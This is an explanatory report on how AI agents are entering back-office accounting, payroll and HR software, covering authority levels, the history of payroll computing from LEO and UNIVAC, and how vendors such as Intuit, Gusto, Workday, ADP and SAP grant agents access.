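# Back-office software as the entry point for autonomous AI agents

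## What back-office software does and what authority an agent can have in it

Back-office software keeps a firm's accounts, pays its staff and stores its employment records. Customers do not see it, but it handles the firm's money, its tax filings and the personal details of everyone on its payroll. Its vendors are now adding AI agents, which are AI models with tools that let them take actions over several steps. In an accounting program, for example, an agent can open an emailed invoice, look up the supplier and prepare the entry for the books.

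Some consultants, software companies and trade journalists expect agents to hold real authority in the back office before they do elsewhere. To judge that claim, readers need to know what the software does and how much an agent can do in it before a person has to approve.

### One firm, one month

Most firms use three kinds of system. Accounting software records what the firm earns, spends, owns and owes. Larger firms often run it inside enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which connects the accounts to purchasing, stock and production. Payroll software calculates each employee's pay and tax and sends the money. Human-resources (HR) software stores job titles, salaries, leave and contracts. Some products do two or three of these jobs.

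Wexley Shelving, an invented American firm, makes shop fittings and pays its 200 employees twice a month. On October 1 a new machine operator starts. An HR coordinator enters the operator's hourly rate and bank account in the HR program, and the payroll program copies them. These details are master data, meaning standing facts that many transactions rely on. A supplier's bank account is another example. Wexley treats the HR program as its system of record for pay rates, meaning that its entries are the official ones. If the HR program lists $24 an hour and the payroll program lists $22, Wexley pays $24 and corrects payroll.

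On October 5 Wexley pays $780 in rent for a storage unit. The figures come from a sample entry in *Starting a Business and Keeping Records* (2024), a guide from the IRS, the US tax authority. Under double-entry bookkeeping, the bookkeeper records the payment twice, as a $780 debit to the rent expense account and a $780 credit to the cash account. (Debit and credit here mean only the left and right sides of an account.) The bookkeeper enters the payment first in a journal, which lists transactions as they happen, and then posts it to the ledger, which sorts all the firm's transactions into accounts. Since every transaction is recorded on both sides, total debits must equal total credits, and unequal totals show that there is an error. Equal totals don't show that every entry is correct, because the books would still balance if the bookkeeper had charged the rent to repairs.

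During the month, a clerk checks each invoice against the order and the goods received (a three-way match) before Wexley pays it. On the 15th and the 31st, the payroll program calculates wages and tax from the hours worked and produces payslips.

The next step is reconciliation, which means comparing the ledger with an outside record and explaining every difference. The IRS advises reconciling the bank account monthly. Suppose Wexley's ledger shows $84,200 in cash and the bank statement shows $91,675. A $7,500 check to a supplier has not yet cleared, and subtracting it brings the bank's figure down to $84,175. The bank also took a $25 fee that nobody recorded. Once the bookkeeper enters it, the ledger shows $84,175 as well. Reconciliation would not reveal rent charged to repairs either, because the cash figure would still be right.

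Reconciliation is part of the month-end close, the work of completing, checking and locking the books. Wexley's accountant adds costs whose bills haven't arrived, looks into odd balances and locks October's books. Managers and lenders then rely on those figures, which are also used in the tax return.

### When an input fits no rule

Firms automated parts of this month's work long before language models. The older methods differ most clearly from agents in cases nobody planned for. Suppose Wexley's steel supplier changes its trading name, so its next invoice matches nothing on the supplier list.

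With fixed-rule automation, the accounting program might have a rule that sends this supplier's invoices to the raw materials account. The new name does not trigger the rule, so the invoice sits in a list of unmatched items until a person deals with it.

Robotic process automation (RPA) repeats fixed keystrokes and rules across several programs, without a language model. At Wexley, an RPA bot might copy invoice details from email into the accounting program, but it would stop at the unknown name. UiPath, which sells RPA software, describes a similar case in its documentation, where a finance program rejects an incomplete phone number and the bot raises an exception. By default the software does not retry, since repeating the step cannot repair bad data, and UiPath suggests notifying a person instead. Even when the data are fine, a moved button or a renamed form field can make a bot fail,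 according to *SHIELDA* (2025), a paper on handling errors in AI agents.

Bots do not always stop when they should. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (2024) reports an interview with the head of revenue operations at a large company that had built an invoice bot. The bot was 60% accurate at launch and took six months of adjustment to reach 95%. Two full-time employees monitored it, because one wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Even so, five people with the bot could do work that had taken twenty.

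An AI agent given Wexley's invoice is likely to propose an answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a language-model agent as one in which the model works through repeated steps toward a goal, rather than giving a single reply to a prompt. Such an agent can search past transactions, find the same address and tax number, and conclude that the invoice is from the old supplier. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes roughly this sequence for the invoice agent in Business Central, the company's ERP product for smaller firms. The agent looks for a match by official registration number, then by similar names and addresses, then with an AI search of the supplier list and past transactions. If it finds none, it offers to create a new supplier record, which a person must approve.

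That flexibility carries a risk because a language model can produce a plausible supplier for almost any invoice, so the product's makers have to build in a way for the agent to stop. Microsoft's agent is meant to stop and ask for help when it is uncertain, which works only as well as it detects its own uncertainty.

Flexibility also costs money. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, had a script and an AI agent fetch medical reports for the same 69 patients from one laboratory website, twice, a week apart. The script made the right decision on 98.9% of the exams and the agent on 96.5%. The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost 3 cents per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost about 19 cents. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a cheap model well behind the best of late 2026, so the accuracy gap is weak evidence about current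 agents. The test also used one stable website, where a script should have the advantage. The result is still a useful warning, because much back-office work is also stable and repetitive.

In practice, firms mix the methods. Many established RPA and workflow platforms now let users insert an AI agent as one step in a fixed process, according to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), and such processes typically run unattended, triggered by a schedule or an event.

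### Five levels of authority

An agent's authority level is the most it may do without a person's approval. Five levels cover most back-office work.

| Level | What the agent may do without approval | Accounting example | HR or payroll example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up and explain records | List customers who are 60 days late | Explain why a payslip is lower than last month's |
| Draft | Prepare an entry that has no effect until a person approves it | Prepare a purchase invoice from a supplier's email | Prepare a pay run from employees' hours |
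| Post | Make the entry in the system of record | Record the $780 rent in the ledger | Enter a day of sick leave in an employee's file |
| Pay or file | Send money or a legal document out of the firm | Pay the steel supplier | Release wages to 200 bank accounts |
| Change rules | Alter a rule or master data that later transactions follow | Replace a supplier's bank account number | Change the overtime rate |

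An agent's authority depends mainly on whether it can act without approval. Rippling, which sells HR and payroll software, advertises an assistant that corrects job titles and department names in bulk. These are master data, but the assistant asks for approval before it acts, so it only has authority to draft changes.

Most of the products whose makers describe their limits can only read data or prepare drafts. Workday, another HR and finance vendor, offers a payroll agent that answers questions about pay data and explains payslips to employees. Microsoft's invoice agent only drafts. Intuit's *Get started with the Payroll AI*, a help page for the QuickBooks accounting software, describes an agent that collects hours by text message, follows up on discrepancies and saves a draft payroll. Agents that post entries are less common, but Intuit also advertises an accounting agent that categorizes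 transactions and reconciles accounts by itself, and flags the items that need approval.

Claims about the top two levels need more care. Accounting Today's *Intuit launches QuickBooks Workforce for HCM, payroll* reports that Intuit's payroll agent can "run payroll on behalf of the business owner", which would put it at pay or file. The help page mentions only the draft. Customers use the help page to set up the agent, so it is probably the better guide to what the agent does by default.

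For changing rules, a QuickBooks community post says that the payroll agent learns a firm's rules for calculating pay and "will update policies as needed", without explaining who approves the update. PYMNTS_PLACEHOLDER

*Payroll Leads AI Shift in the Back Office*, an article on the payments news site PYMNTS, relays a vendor's statement that agents autonomously update tax brackets and benefit eligibility rules, but names no employer where this happens. In a more modest example, the trade publication CFO Dive reports that Microsoft's account reconciliation agent proposes updates to rules and gradually becomes more autonomous.

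An agent's authority level is a setting that can be changed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from what an agent is capable of, and ranks it by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. That scale measures how closely a person is involved, while authority levels measure what the agent can affect. For example, an agent that runs all night unsupervised may still have read-only access.

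Paychex, a payroll provider, sets an agent's authority task by task. An agent may check hours against payroll records, with a person reviewing afterwards. Tax filings, back pay and garnishments (court-ordered deductions from wages) need approval first, and a person decides a dismissed employee's final paycheck. Paychex says a task can move from prior approval to later review after several consistent pay cycles. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* similarly describes some steps in its invoice process as mandatory for now but optional in time.

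### Why changing rules ranks highest

Unlike a single wrong payment, a wrong rule repeats its error in every later transaction that uses the rule. Suppose an agent at Wexley changes the overtime rate from 1.5 times normal pay to 1.25. If 120 hourly workers earn $24 an hour and each works five overtime hours per pay run, each loses $30 per run. The firm underpays them by $3,600 per run, or $21,600 over the six runs in a quarter. Debits still equal credits, and the bank statement agrees with the ledger because the bank paid the amounts the payroll program sent, so neither check reveals the error.

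Master data work the same way. If an agent replaces the steel supplier's bank account number with a wrong one, later invoices will still be genuine and match their orders, but the payments will go to the wrong account. The manager who approves a payment sees a real invoice for the right amount. An agent that can edit bank details but only draft payments therefore has something close to the power to pay. Separation of duties, the rule that no single person may both start and approve a transaction, exists partly to prevent this.

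If nobody catches a rule change before the next transaction, the rule produces payments that are as hard to recall as one made directly, and more of them. One could still reasonably rank payment above rule changes, because a firm can restore an old rule in a minute, while some payroll actions, as Paychex points out, cannot be recalled after submission.

### Three versions of the claim

"The back office comes first" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

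The usage claim is that agents, whatever their level of authority, will be most used in the back office first. The World Economic Forum's *How AI agents are revolutionizing administration for businesses* (2025) comes close, arguing that the more important AI shift is under way in administrative work. Its main figure is that 63% of the automation ideas gathered from more than 60 companies were repetitive administrative tasks. The figure comes from Nova Mundi, a firm that helps companies find such tasks, and it measures what companies want to automate, not what they use. The article also describes agents as carrying out rule-based, repetitive functions, which sounds more like RPA than agents.

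Zachary Aron, who leads Deloitte's payments practice, is quoted in Payments Dive as expecting agents to take on reconciliation and invoice matching, with firms starting where transactions vary little. In the test by Schulz and colleagues, a script beat the agent on that kind of work, so the same argument could favor cheaper automation. Usage data showing more agent work in software development or customer service than in accounting, payroll and HR would count against the claim that agents are used most in the back office, even if many back-office products were on sale.

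The approval claim is that agents will first act without approval in back-office software, which means having the authority to post or above. BCG, the consultancy, forecasts something similar, with supplier payments, expenses and payroll running autonomously and people handling only the exceptions. The claim fails if agents elsewhere routinely change live software or settle customer complaints by themselves while back-office agents still wait for a person to approve their drafts. This is hard to measure when people approve drafts without looking, because the agent then has more authority in practice than on paper.

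The commitment claim, the strongest, is that agents will first commit a firm's money and legal duties in the back office, by paying suppliers, releasing wages or filing returns. It would be false if agents first did so by granting refunds, buying advertising or agreeing contracts. When a customer-service agent grants a refund and the accounting program merely sends the money, the commitment happened in customer service. A rent payment that leaves Wexley's account on the 5th of every month under a fixed schedule is not evidence either way, because no agent chose to make it.

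## How payroll and accounting brought earlier automation into firms

The history of business computing partly supports the expectation that agents will gain authority in the back office first. The British caterer J. Lyons and the American manufacturer General Electric (GE) both put payroll on their first business computers in the 1950s, and payroll and accounting have been standard uses of business software ever since. Payroll helped to sell computers to ordinary firms, but another job ran first on both of those machines, and GE's payroll went badly enough to worry other buyers.

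### LEO and UNIVAC

J. Lyons and Co., which ran bakeries and tea shops, built its own computer, LEO (Lyons Electronic Office), because it couldn't find a contractor to do it. Our Computer Heritage's *LEO I delivery list* (2024) dates the machine's first business job to September 5, 1951. LEO calculated the value of the week's output of bread and cakes so that managers could see costs and profit margins.

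That was accounting work, but Lyons had not planned to begin with it. David Caminer, who managed LEO's applications, recalls in *Behind the Curtain at LEO* (2003) that he specified the bakery job to fill time during a delay. Lyons mainly wanted to run payroll, which needed faster equipment for getting data in and results out. A payroll program takes in several facts about each of thousands of people, does a little arithmetic and prints a payslip for each, while a scientific calculation of the time might start from a few numbers and repeat the same steps for hours. Lyons commissioned magnetic tape equipment for payroll from an electrical firm, but it never became reliable. John Simmons, the company's chief comptroller, later estimated that using existing equipment from the start would have saved at least a couple of years.

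Lyons ran a successful payroll trial on its LEO computer in January 1953 and went live early in 1954. LEO worked out one employee's pay in 1.5 seconds, a task that took an experienced clerk eight minutes. At those rates, a weekly payroll for 10,000 employees would take about 1,330 hours of clerical work, or 33 clerks working 40 hours each, compared with a little over four hours on LEO.

Simmons still held the system back. LEO depended on several thousand fragile vacuum tubes and Lyons had no second machine, so trials went on after Caminer's team had declared the program ready. Lyons then limited its own payroll on LEO to 10,000 people until a backup was ready in May 1957, and clerks continued to calculate one group bonus by hand. Canada's government was less patient with its Phoenix pay system, which mispaid large numbers of public servants after its launch in 2016. Lyons was less careful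 with its customers, and took on the payroll of Ford's Dagenham car plant while it had no backup. That payroll grew to another 10,000 people. Nothing went seriously wrong, but Caminer came to think the extra work could have been as big a mistake as the magnetic tape.

GE became the first private American company to buy a computer when it purchased a UNIVAC I for its new appliance factory in Louisville, Kentucky. The machine arrived in January 1954, according to Computerworld's *GE Appliance Park Still an IT Innovator* (2001), though one of the programmers remembers early 1955. In *GE and UNIVAC* (Harvard Business Review, 1954), project director Roddy Osborn argued that the machine could pay for itself by handling payroll for 5,000 employees and running two hours a day.

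GE's advisers at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen expected the computer to process pay for 10,000 employees in two hours, or 0.7 seconds each. The first attempt had not finished after 40 hours, which is more than 14 seconds each. Joseph Glickauf, who led the Arthur Andersen team, told Computerworld that they had wrongly assumed they could load the input and let the machine run. It stopped at every error, and people then had to correct the data and run the program again. GE's pay rules were also complicated, with union wages, piecework, salaried staff and several pay scales. The team spent seven months rewriting the program, and by one account it could not handle the full workload until late 1956. Several people who were there said GE dismissed Osborn over the delay.

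Other work on GE's Louisville computer went better than payroll. Grad (2006), in *The First Commercial Computer Application at General Electric*, describes writing programs to control production in the dishwasher department in three months and debugging them for three more. They were the first productive programs on the machine, well ahead of the payroll work it is famous for. Meanwhile, news of the payroll trouble made other potential customers nervous, according to the Computer History Museum's *Making UNIVAC a Business*.

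### What most firms used computers for

*The Chromium-Plated Tabulator* (Haigh, 2001) cites a 1957 survey by the National Office Management Association, an American trade body. Half of the firms with more than 5,000 office workers already had a large computer, three years after GE's. Of the computers in use, 56% ran engineering calculations, 38% ran payroll and 38% ran inventory control.

Engineers therefore used computers before payroll departments did. Their lead was shrinking, though, because companies still waiting for their first computer were much less likely to have reserved it for technical work. Inventory control was the most popular planned use. Among firms that already had computers, 98% either used them for inventory control or planned to.

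About a third of all firms in the same survey already used punched-card machines, which sorted and totaled records stored as holes in cards, while only 0.4% had a large computer. The three most common punched-card jobs were sales statistics, payroll and inventory, and firms moved the same three to computers. Cards had spread slowly. Yates's *Co-evolution of Information Processing Technology and Use* opens with their inventor, Herman Hollerith, demonstrating them to 25 life insurance actuaries in 1890. According to Haigh, cards became mainstream in corporate administration only in the 1930s, and firms used them for actuarial work and cost accounting before billing and payroll.

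Some firms probably chose payroll because others had. GE's publicity steered later buyers toward payroll, and a research group at Harvard worried at the time that firms were blindly following the leaders. If so, the number of firms that chose payroll overstates how well it suited the new machines.

### From payroll bureaus to subscriptions

Smaller firms could not afford their own computers. IBM's popular 650 rented for about $3,750 a month. Automatic Payrolls, a tiny New Jersey company founded in 1949, collected its clients' time sheets and sent back payslips and checks. It charged 25 cents per employee for each weekly payroll, so a firm with 200 employees would have paid $50 a week.

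Automatic Payrolls, now called Automatic Data Processing (ADP), had no computer for its first 12 years. Haigh's biographical sketch *Frank Lautenberg* (2004), about the salesman who became its chief executive, describes the partners doing payrolls at night with adding machines. They installed punched-card equipment in 1957 and an IBM computer in 1961, so their clients had outsourced payroll before it was computerized. The computer made the business much easier to expand, because ADP could install the same program in every firm it bought. By 1982 it had bought more than 100 firms, and its annual revenue had grown from about $400,000 in 1961 to $669 million. ADP (2026) reports more than 1.1 million clients. Paychex, a later rival, also began by entering payrolls by hand, in 1971, and 50 years later it paid one in 12 private-sector employees in the United States.

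ADP was one of many service bureaus, companies that did other firms' computing for a fee. Here too, scientific users came first. Haigh's *ADAPSO and the Service Bureau Industry, 1961–1968* (2004), a history of the bureaus' trade association, mentions a 1955 list of 36 computing centers, most of them at universities. Business customers came later, and many were medium-sized firms that wanted a share of a large machine. At the biggest independent bureau, about 60% of the work came from firms with no computer, and the rest was overflow from firms that had one. Payroll suited bureaus well because one program could serve many clients with little rewriting.

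Packaged software later let firms buy a finished program and run it themselves. Five former IBM employees founded SAP in Germany in 1972, and their first programs, for a chemical company, handled payroll and accounting. The ERP packages that SAP and others sold in the 1990s descend from both finance software and software for planning factory materials.

Large firms adopted ERP first, and small ones are still doing so. Eurostat's *Larger enterprises used more e-business apps in 2025* (2026) puts use at 89% of large firms in the European Union and 41% of small ones, up from 86% and 38% two years earlier. Among firms of all sizes, use rose by 5.4 percentage points between 2021 and 2023, according to Eurostat's *E-business integration*. Most small firms in the EU still don't use ERP, about three decades after it became common in big companies, though many probably have a simpler accounting program.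 Eurostat counts any use of ERP, so its figures can't show whether firms started with the finance modules.

From the 2000s, cloud subscriptions removed the need to own a server, which mattered most to small firms. Robotic process automation (RPA) spread mainly in the 2010s, often in large companies whose old programs did not connect to one another. These companies could use a bot to copy data between two programs without replacing either.

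Each of these steps moved some decisions into software and left others with people.

| Step | What the software or vendor did without asking | What people still decided |
|---|---|---|
| Company-owned computer | Calculated pay and printed payslips | Pay rates, hours and any case the program rejected |
| Payroll bureau | Applied one program to many firms' payrolls | Who was on the payroll and what hours they had worked |
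| ERP package | Carried an order or delivery from one department's records into the ledger | The rules chosen at installation, and exceptions to them |
| Cloud subscription | Updated the program and its tax rates for all customers at once | The firm's own settings and pay data |
| RPA | Typed entries that a clerk would have typed | The script, and any case it could not process |

Judged only by the actions it could trigger, payroll software reached the "pay or file" level of authority decades ago, because bureaus' computers printed the checks. But people had already decided whom to pay and how much when they wrote the program and filled in the time sheets, much as people at Wexley had settled the monthly rent.

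### What speeds adoption and what slows it

Haigh explains why payroll attracted early computer buyers. A large company ran it every week, in the same way, for tens of thousands of people. Tax, overtime, union dues and pensions made the arithmetic slow to do by hand, and managers could not remove much of the complexity because it came from the law. Many firms had already centralized payroll and coded the data on punched cards.

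The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argue in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) that computers replace workers in routine tasks, meaning those a machine can do by following explicit rules, and help workers who solve unfamiliar problems or handle complex communication. Their examples of routine work include record-keeping and calculation. As computing gets cheaper, firms buy more of it to do these tasks.

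Office jobs that look routine often include a good deal of other work. In the 1950s, estimates of the savings from a computer were based on cutting most or all of the clerks in a department. Haigh reports that later studies put the real potential at between zero and 25%, because clerical work was much less routine than buyers had assumed. Many firms said only that their clerical staff had grown more slowly.

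Firms ordered hundreds of computers before anyone could demonstrate a saving, based on feasibility studies full of guesses. This weakens the idea that payroll spread because its savings were easy to measure. One careful estimate from 1956 found that buying a computer would pay off if it lasted ten years, but that neither buying nor renting would if it lasted five. Caminer toured large American installations in 1958 and often could not work out how their owners had justified them. Savings from payroll were easy to predict, which helped salespeople, but the predictions were often wrong.

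A job that returns every week, such as payroll, fills a predictable number of machine hours, which made it easier to justify owning a computer. But a late payroll does more harm than a late calculation. Caminer observed that most scientists of the time could wait a day or two for results, while bakery workers could not wait for their wages. Lyons therefore ran extra trials and capped the number of staff on the system.

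The larger obstacle has usually been reorganizing work around a new system. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein call this co-invention, meaning the inventing that users must do themselves before a general technology is useful to them. In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996), they used it to explain why many large users were slow to move from mainframes to networks of smaller computers. Big business systems had years of a firm's own procedures built into them, and firms had to rework those procedures before the cheaper hardware was worth having. On this account, the back office can be among the slower places to change because firms automated it early.

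Firms can avoid much of this cost by leaving their procedures alone. The Harvard group found a company that had put its existing payroll system on the computer unchanged, because a consultant thought new machines were enough for the clerks to cope with at once. RPA also automates existing procedures. The drawback is that the firm keeps any inefficiencies in the old procedure.

Agents may be cheap to start using for the same reason. Kristina McElheran, who studies how firms adopt technology, argues in Eastwood's *The who, what, and where of AI adoption in America* that AI is more like a tool for a single task than like enterprise software, which needs completely different workflows. She adds that when a firm improves one part of a system, the rest has to improve too. Suppose an agent at Wexley drafts 300 invoices overnight and a manager needs two minutes to check each one. That adds up to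 ten hours of checking, so Wexley must hire another checker, check less, or redesign its approvals.

### Rules written in advance and cases interpreted on the spot

The analogy between early computers and agents is weakest on who interprets the rules. GE's pay rules needed a lot of interpretation, but people did it once, while writing the program, and the machine then applied their answers every week. The machine stopped when it reached a case they had not foreseen. An agent interprets each case as it arrives, as with Wexley's renamed steel supplier, and can misinterpret one without stopping.

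Software already does most of the back-office work that follows fixed rules, and a firm gains little by giving that work to an agent that is slower and costs more per case. The remaining work is largely what kept clerks employed in the 1950s, such as chasing missing details and deciding what an odd invoice is for. Early success with routine payroll is weak evidence that machines will do this work well. It is better evidence that less has to be built before an agent can act in the back office, because the records are already digital and the software can already pay people.

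The difference may be smaller than it looks. An agent can write a rule or a short script for a person to check, and ordinary software can run it from then on. The interpretation then happens at the start, as it did at GE. This works for recurring cases, but less well for the one-off cases where an agent is most useful.

Software that follows fixed rules can also get the books wrong. Britain's Post Office prosecuted branch operators using faulty figures from its Horizon accounting system. But fixed rules are easier to test than an agent's judgment. Lyons checked its payroll program with parallel runs, processing the same pay by the old and new methods, so any difference meant a mistake in one of them. Parallel runs are harder to use with an agent because two competent bookkeepers can disagree about whether a $4,000 bill is for a repair or a new asset. The firm has to decide whose answer is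 right before it can count the agent's errors.

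## How agents reach firms through software they already use

A firm that wants an agent in its payroll or accounting program mainly has to grant it access. It can use an agent the vendor has built into the product, add one from the vendor's marketplace, hire an outside accounting firm that uses agents, or connect a general-purpose agent, such as Anthropic's Claude, to its systems. The firm's own managers decide very little on some of these routes.

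| Route | Who grants access | Whose credentials the agent uses | On by default? | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the product | The vendor, through an update, or the firm's administrator | The signed-in user's, or an account of its own | Depends on the vendor | Usually the administrator, but sometimes only the vendor |
| Vendor's marketplace | The firm's administrator, who subscribes and consents | A set that the vendor issues for each client | No | The administrator |
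| Outside accounting firm | The client gives the accountants a login, and they choose the tools | The accountants' | The client may not know | The accountants; the client can only remove their login |
| General-purpose agent | The firm's administrator and the employee who connects it | Usually the employee's | No | The firm, or a software vendor that blocks outside agents |

### Agents built into the product

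Intuit includes an accounting agent in most QuickBooks Online subscriptions, so customers get it without deciding to buy it. According to Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features*, the agent groups the bank transactions it rates as near certain, and the user can review them and post them all with one click. The agent automatically posts only paychecks and payroll taxes paid by QuickBooks Payroll, and bills the customer paid through QuickBooks. Intuit can match these easily because it handled the payment and has both records. Another version of the help page, *Learn about Accounting AI features*, lists the one-click review but no automatic posting.

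Intuit has given QuickBooks customers conflicting answers about turning off AI features. Its overview says they cannot currently turn the features off individually. But an employee replying to *How do I turn off AI on my QuickBooks Online account?* confirmed that customers could turn off the payroll agent and go back to an older banking page without AI categorization, perhaps only for a limited time. The payroll agent also has to be set up before it can be used. An administrator reviews a plan, and Intuit asks employees for consent before the agent contacts them about their hours.

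Gusto, which sells payroll software to small businesses, launched an agent called Cofounder on June 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *Gusto Introduces an 'AI Teammate' for Small Businesses*). Customers need an invitation, and only a full administrator can use the agent. By default, Cofounder needs approval before it views or changes anything, but the administrator can switch each type of data to "no access" or "always allow".

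According to Workday's *Setup Considerations* (2026), an administrator must register, configure and activate an agent before it can run, and can deactivate it later. Workday's *Agent Security* (2026) describes two ways for the agent to run. In delegate mode, it acts for a user and can do only what both the user's permissions and its own enabled skills allow, so a clerk who cannot see salaries cannot get them by asking the agent. In ambient mode, it runs on a schedule or after an event, with its own account and permissions and no user involved. The audit log records the agent in both modes, and also the user in delegate mode.

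### Agents from a vendor's marketplace

On March 2, 2026, ADP (2026) opened a section for AI agents in its online marketplace. The first partners include Salary.com, Tapcheck and G-P. The agents find and contact job candidates, prepare compliance documents and build reports from staff data. Partners must accept ADP's principles on human oversight, monitoring, explainability and bias, but ADP mentions no test that an agent has to pass.

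A marketplace agent gets a client's data only after the client agrees. OrgChart, an ordinary marketplace app that draws organization charts, tells administrators to click "Allow" in ADP's consent manager before it can pull staff records. The administrator also sets which sensitive fields the app sees, and OrgChart asks for unmasked pay rates if the customer wants salaries on the chart. ADP gives the partner one set of credentials for the app and another for each subscribing client, so Wexley could cancel without affecting other clients' connections.

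An outside agent can also need many permissions at once. Auditoria, which sells agents for finance departments, sends each Workday customer a file listing every tool its agent requires. The customer's staff create the agent from that file and decide whether to authorize it, but an administrator who receives a ready-made list may well accept all of it.

### Agents at an outside accounting firm

Many small firms hand their books or payroll to an accountant, who needs a login. Accounting Prose's *How to provide access to Gusto* asks each client to create an administrator account for its accountants with "all access". The instructions don't concern AI, but if an accounting firm with such logins adopted an agent, the agent could reach every client's payroll without any client changing a setting. Gusto's Cofounder would still ask for approval before submitting a payroll, although someone at the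 accounting firm could give it. The client could remove the login, but would then lose its accountant's help.

Kinter launched "AI accountants" in June 2026 and describes them as working autonomously, according to *Kinter Releases Autonomous Workforce for Accounting Teams* (Bramwell, 2026). That could mean anything from drafting entries overnight to posting them.

Gusto's six agents for accounting firms, also from June 2026, help accountants win business and do no bookkeeping. They audit the firm's website, look for prospective clients, write sales emails, compare the firm's image with its competitors', prepare pitches and model prices. The email agent sends messages after the accountant approves them. Another company, Gumloop, provides the agents, and Gusto offers each firm one free license during a two-month trial (*Introducing Accountant Firm Development Agents*). Counting these as back-office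 agents would overstate the evidence for the usage claim.

### General-purpose agents

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, as a preview in January 2026. In February it added plugins that adapt the agent to work in HR, financial analysis, investment banking and wealth management. VentureBeat reports that administrators can set up a private plugin marketplace and control which plugins employees can use. The agent reaches other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. February's new connectors covered Gmail, Google Drive, DocuSign and financial data services such as FactSet, but no payroll or accounting program. The finance plugins mostly serve analysts and investors. To use Cowork in its ledger, Wexley would need another connection, which the accounting vendor could refuse.

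SAP bars outside agents from using its APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, to plan or carry out actions except by routes it approves, according to Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI*. It began enforcing this policy on June 9, 2026, by blocking one method of bulk data extraction. Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* reports an SAP executive's view that agents can connect only through Joule, SAP's own AI assistant. ASUG, an SAP user group, lists an MCP gateway as another route, so the rule may be looser than the executive suggested.

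SAP says the policy is necessary to govern a system that many customers share. In ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*, chief executive Christian Klein adds that SAP must slow "mass data requests" to protect performance. That is a good reason to cap requests, but a cap could apply equally to SAP's agents and everyone else's. DSAG, a second user group, worries in *New SAP API Policy* that SAP will start charging for access, and points out that partners' add-on products often use interfaces SAP never documented.

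Intuit is more permissive, which creates a different problem. Accountants can lock an account in QuickBooks to stop new transactions from being posted to it. Intuit then stops its own predictions and bank rules from posting there, but still lets third-party apps do so to avoid breaking their connections. An outside agent connected as a third-party app can therefore post to a rent account even after a bookkeeper has locked it.

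Gusto lets customers connect Cofounder to outside MCP services, and it states in its terms that it has not vetted them and that the employer carries the risk. To end a connection, an employer must disconnect it both in Gusto and on the other platform.

### What the documentation allows

Judged by what their makers document, most of these agents stay at read or draft unless a customer decides otherwise.

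| Product | What it may do without approval | Authority level |
|---|---|---|
| Intuit accounting agent | Post matches for payments made through QuickBooks | Post, for a narrow set |
| Intuit payroll agent | Collect hours and save a draft payroll | Draft |
| Gusto Cofounder | By default, nothing; under "always allow", make changes but not submit payroll | Draft by default; post or higher if the administrator allows it |
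| Workday agents | Whatever the administrator permits | Set by the customer |
| SAP Joule | Create, update or delete records when a user asks | Post, at a user's request |
| ADP marketplace agents | Find candidates, prepare documents and build reports | Mostly read and draft |
| Claude Cowork | Work on files and in connected programs | Draft, for a firm's books |

Marketing often describes more autonomy than the products have. Workday's *Understanding AI agents* describes payroll agents that "detect and fix data errors", but the payroll agent it offers can only read data. Intuit advertises an agent that reconciles accounts, but according to its help page, the agent points out possible problems while the customer reconciles. Intuit's payroll agent can run a payroll only after the owner approves it. Rippling's assistant turns a messy spreadsheet of bonuses into a payroll run and, according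 to PYMNTS, leaves it for review.

SAP's Joule is harder to classify. SAP's training course *Exploring Joule & Joule Agents* describes the assistant creating a sales order or changing a customer's address when a user asks. The user's request is a kind of approval, but it comes before the work, so it cannot catch a mistake in the result. SAPinsider reports that SAP's agents stay within the user's permissions and need a person's approval to email a customer.

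Gusto's settings matter most for the agent's authority. Cofounder can update an employee's pay or payment method, which are master data. Gusto always requires approval for "sensitive actions", such as submitting payroll and paying contractors. If changes to bank details don't count as sensitive, an administrator who chooses "always allow" lets the agent redirect wages, though it still cannot release them without approval. As with a changed supplier account, the person who approves the next payroll would see nothing wrong. Gusto should list every action it treats as sensitive.

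### The vendors' head start

An existing vendor's main advantage is probably that its agent needs no new connection. Workday's delegate mode reuses permissions the customer has already set up for its staff, whereas an outsider such as Auditoria has to get its own permissions approved.

Vendors also have an advantage in data. In CPA Practice Advisor's *ADP Launches AI Agents to Solve Workforce Challenges*, the analyst Holger Mueller, quoted in ADP's publicity, argues that ADP's data gives better insights than products built on generic data can. An outside agent can get Wexley's own records if Wexley consents, but not the pooled records of ADP's other clients, which might help show that a salary is unusual for the job. Neither set of records would show what an odd invoice is for. That answer may be in an email, which a general-purpose agent could read, or only in a colleague's memory. Peter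 McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, calls the last case an organizational problem, not a technical one.

Low prices also help agents reach firms. Intuit bundles its accounting agent, and Workday charges nothing extra for the registry where customers manage agents. Some introductory offers may be temporary. Gusto's Cofounder is free for early customers, but Gusto reserves the right to charge for it, and SAP included an HR agent in its basic AI offer for a promotion planned to last until May 2026. Bundling makes adoption hard to measure, because a customer can have an agent for months without using it.

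The last advantages are trust and the trouble of switching, and Intuit tested both in 2026. In *Updates to QuickBooks Workforce Taxes*, Intuit community manager katelynner (2026) announced that from July 1 Intuit would automatically pay and file payroll taxes for every customer who had set them up, and that customers could no longer turn this off. The software follows fixed rules and is not an agent, but the change shows that a vendor can move a task to "pay or file" for all its customers. Intuit promised to cover penalties and interest from its own errors if the customer's information was accurate and on time.

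Many of the customers who replied were furious. Several said they would leave, including one who was moving to Xero, a rival accounting program. Another had used the payroll product for more than a decade and did not trust Intuit to handle the taxes. One had put off changing payroll services because it was a hassle, and called the announcement the final push. Angry customers are more likely to post than contented ones, so the thread cannot show how many left. But it suggests that the hassle of switching protects a vendor only up to a point, and that customers may object more to losing a choice than to automation itself.

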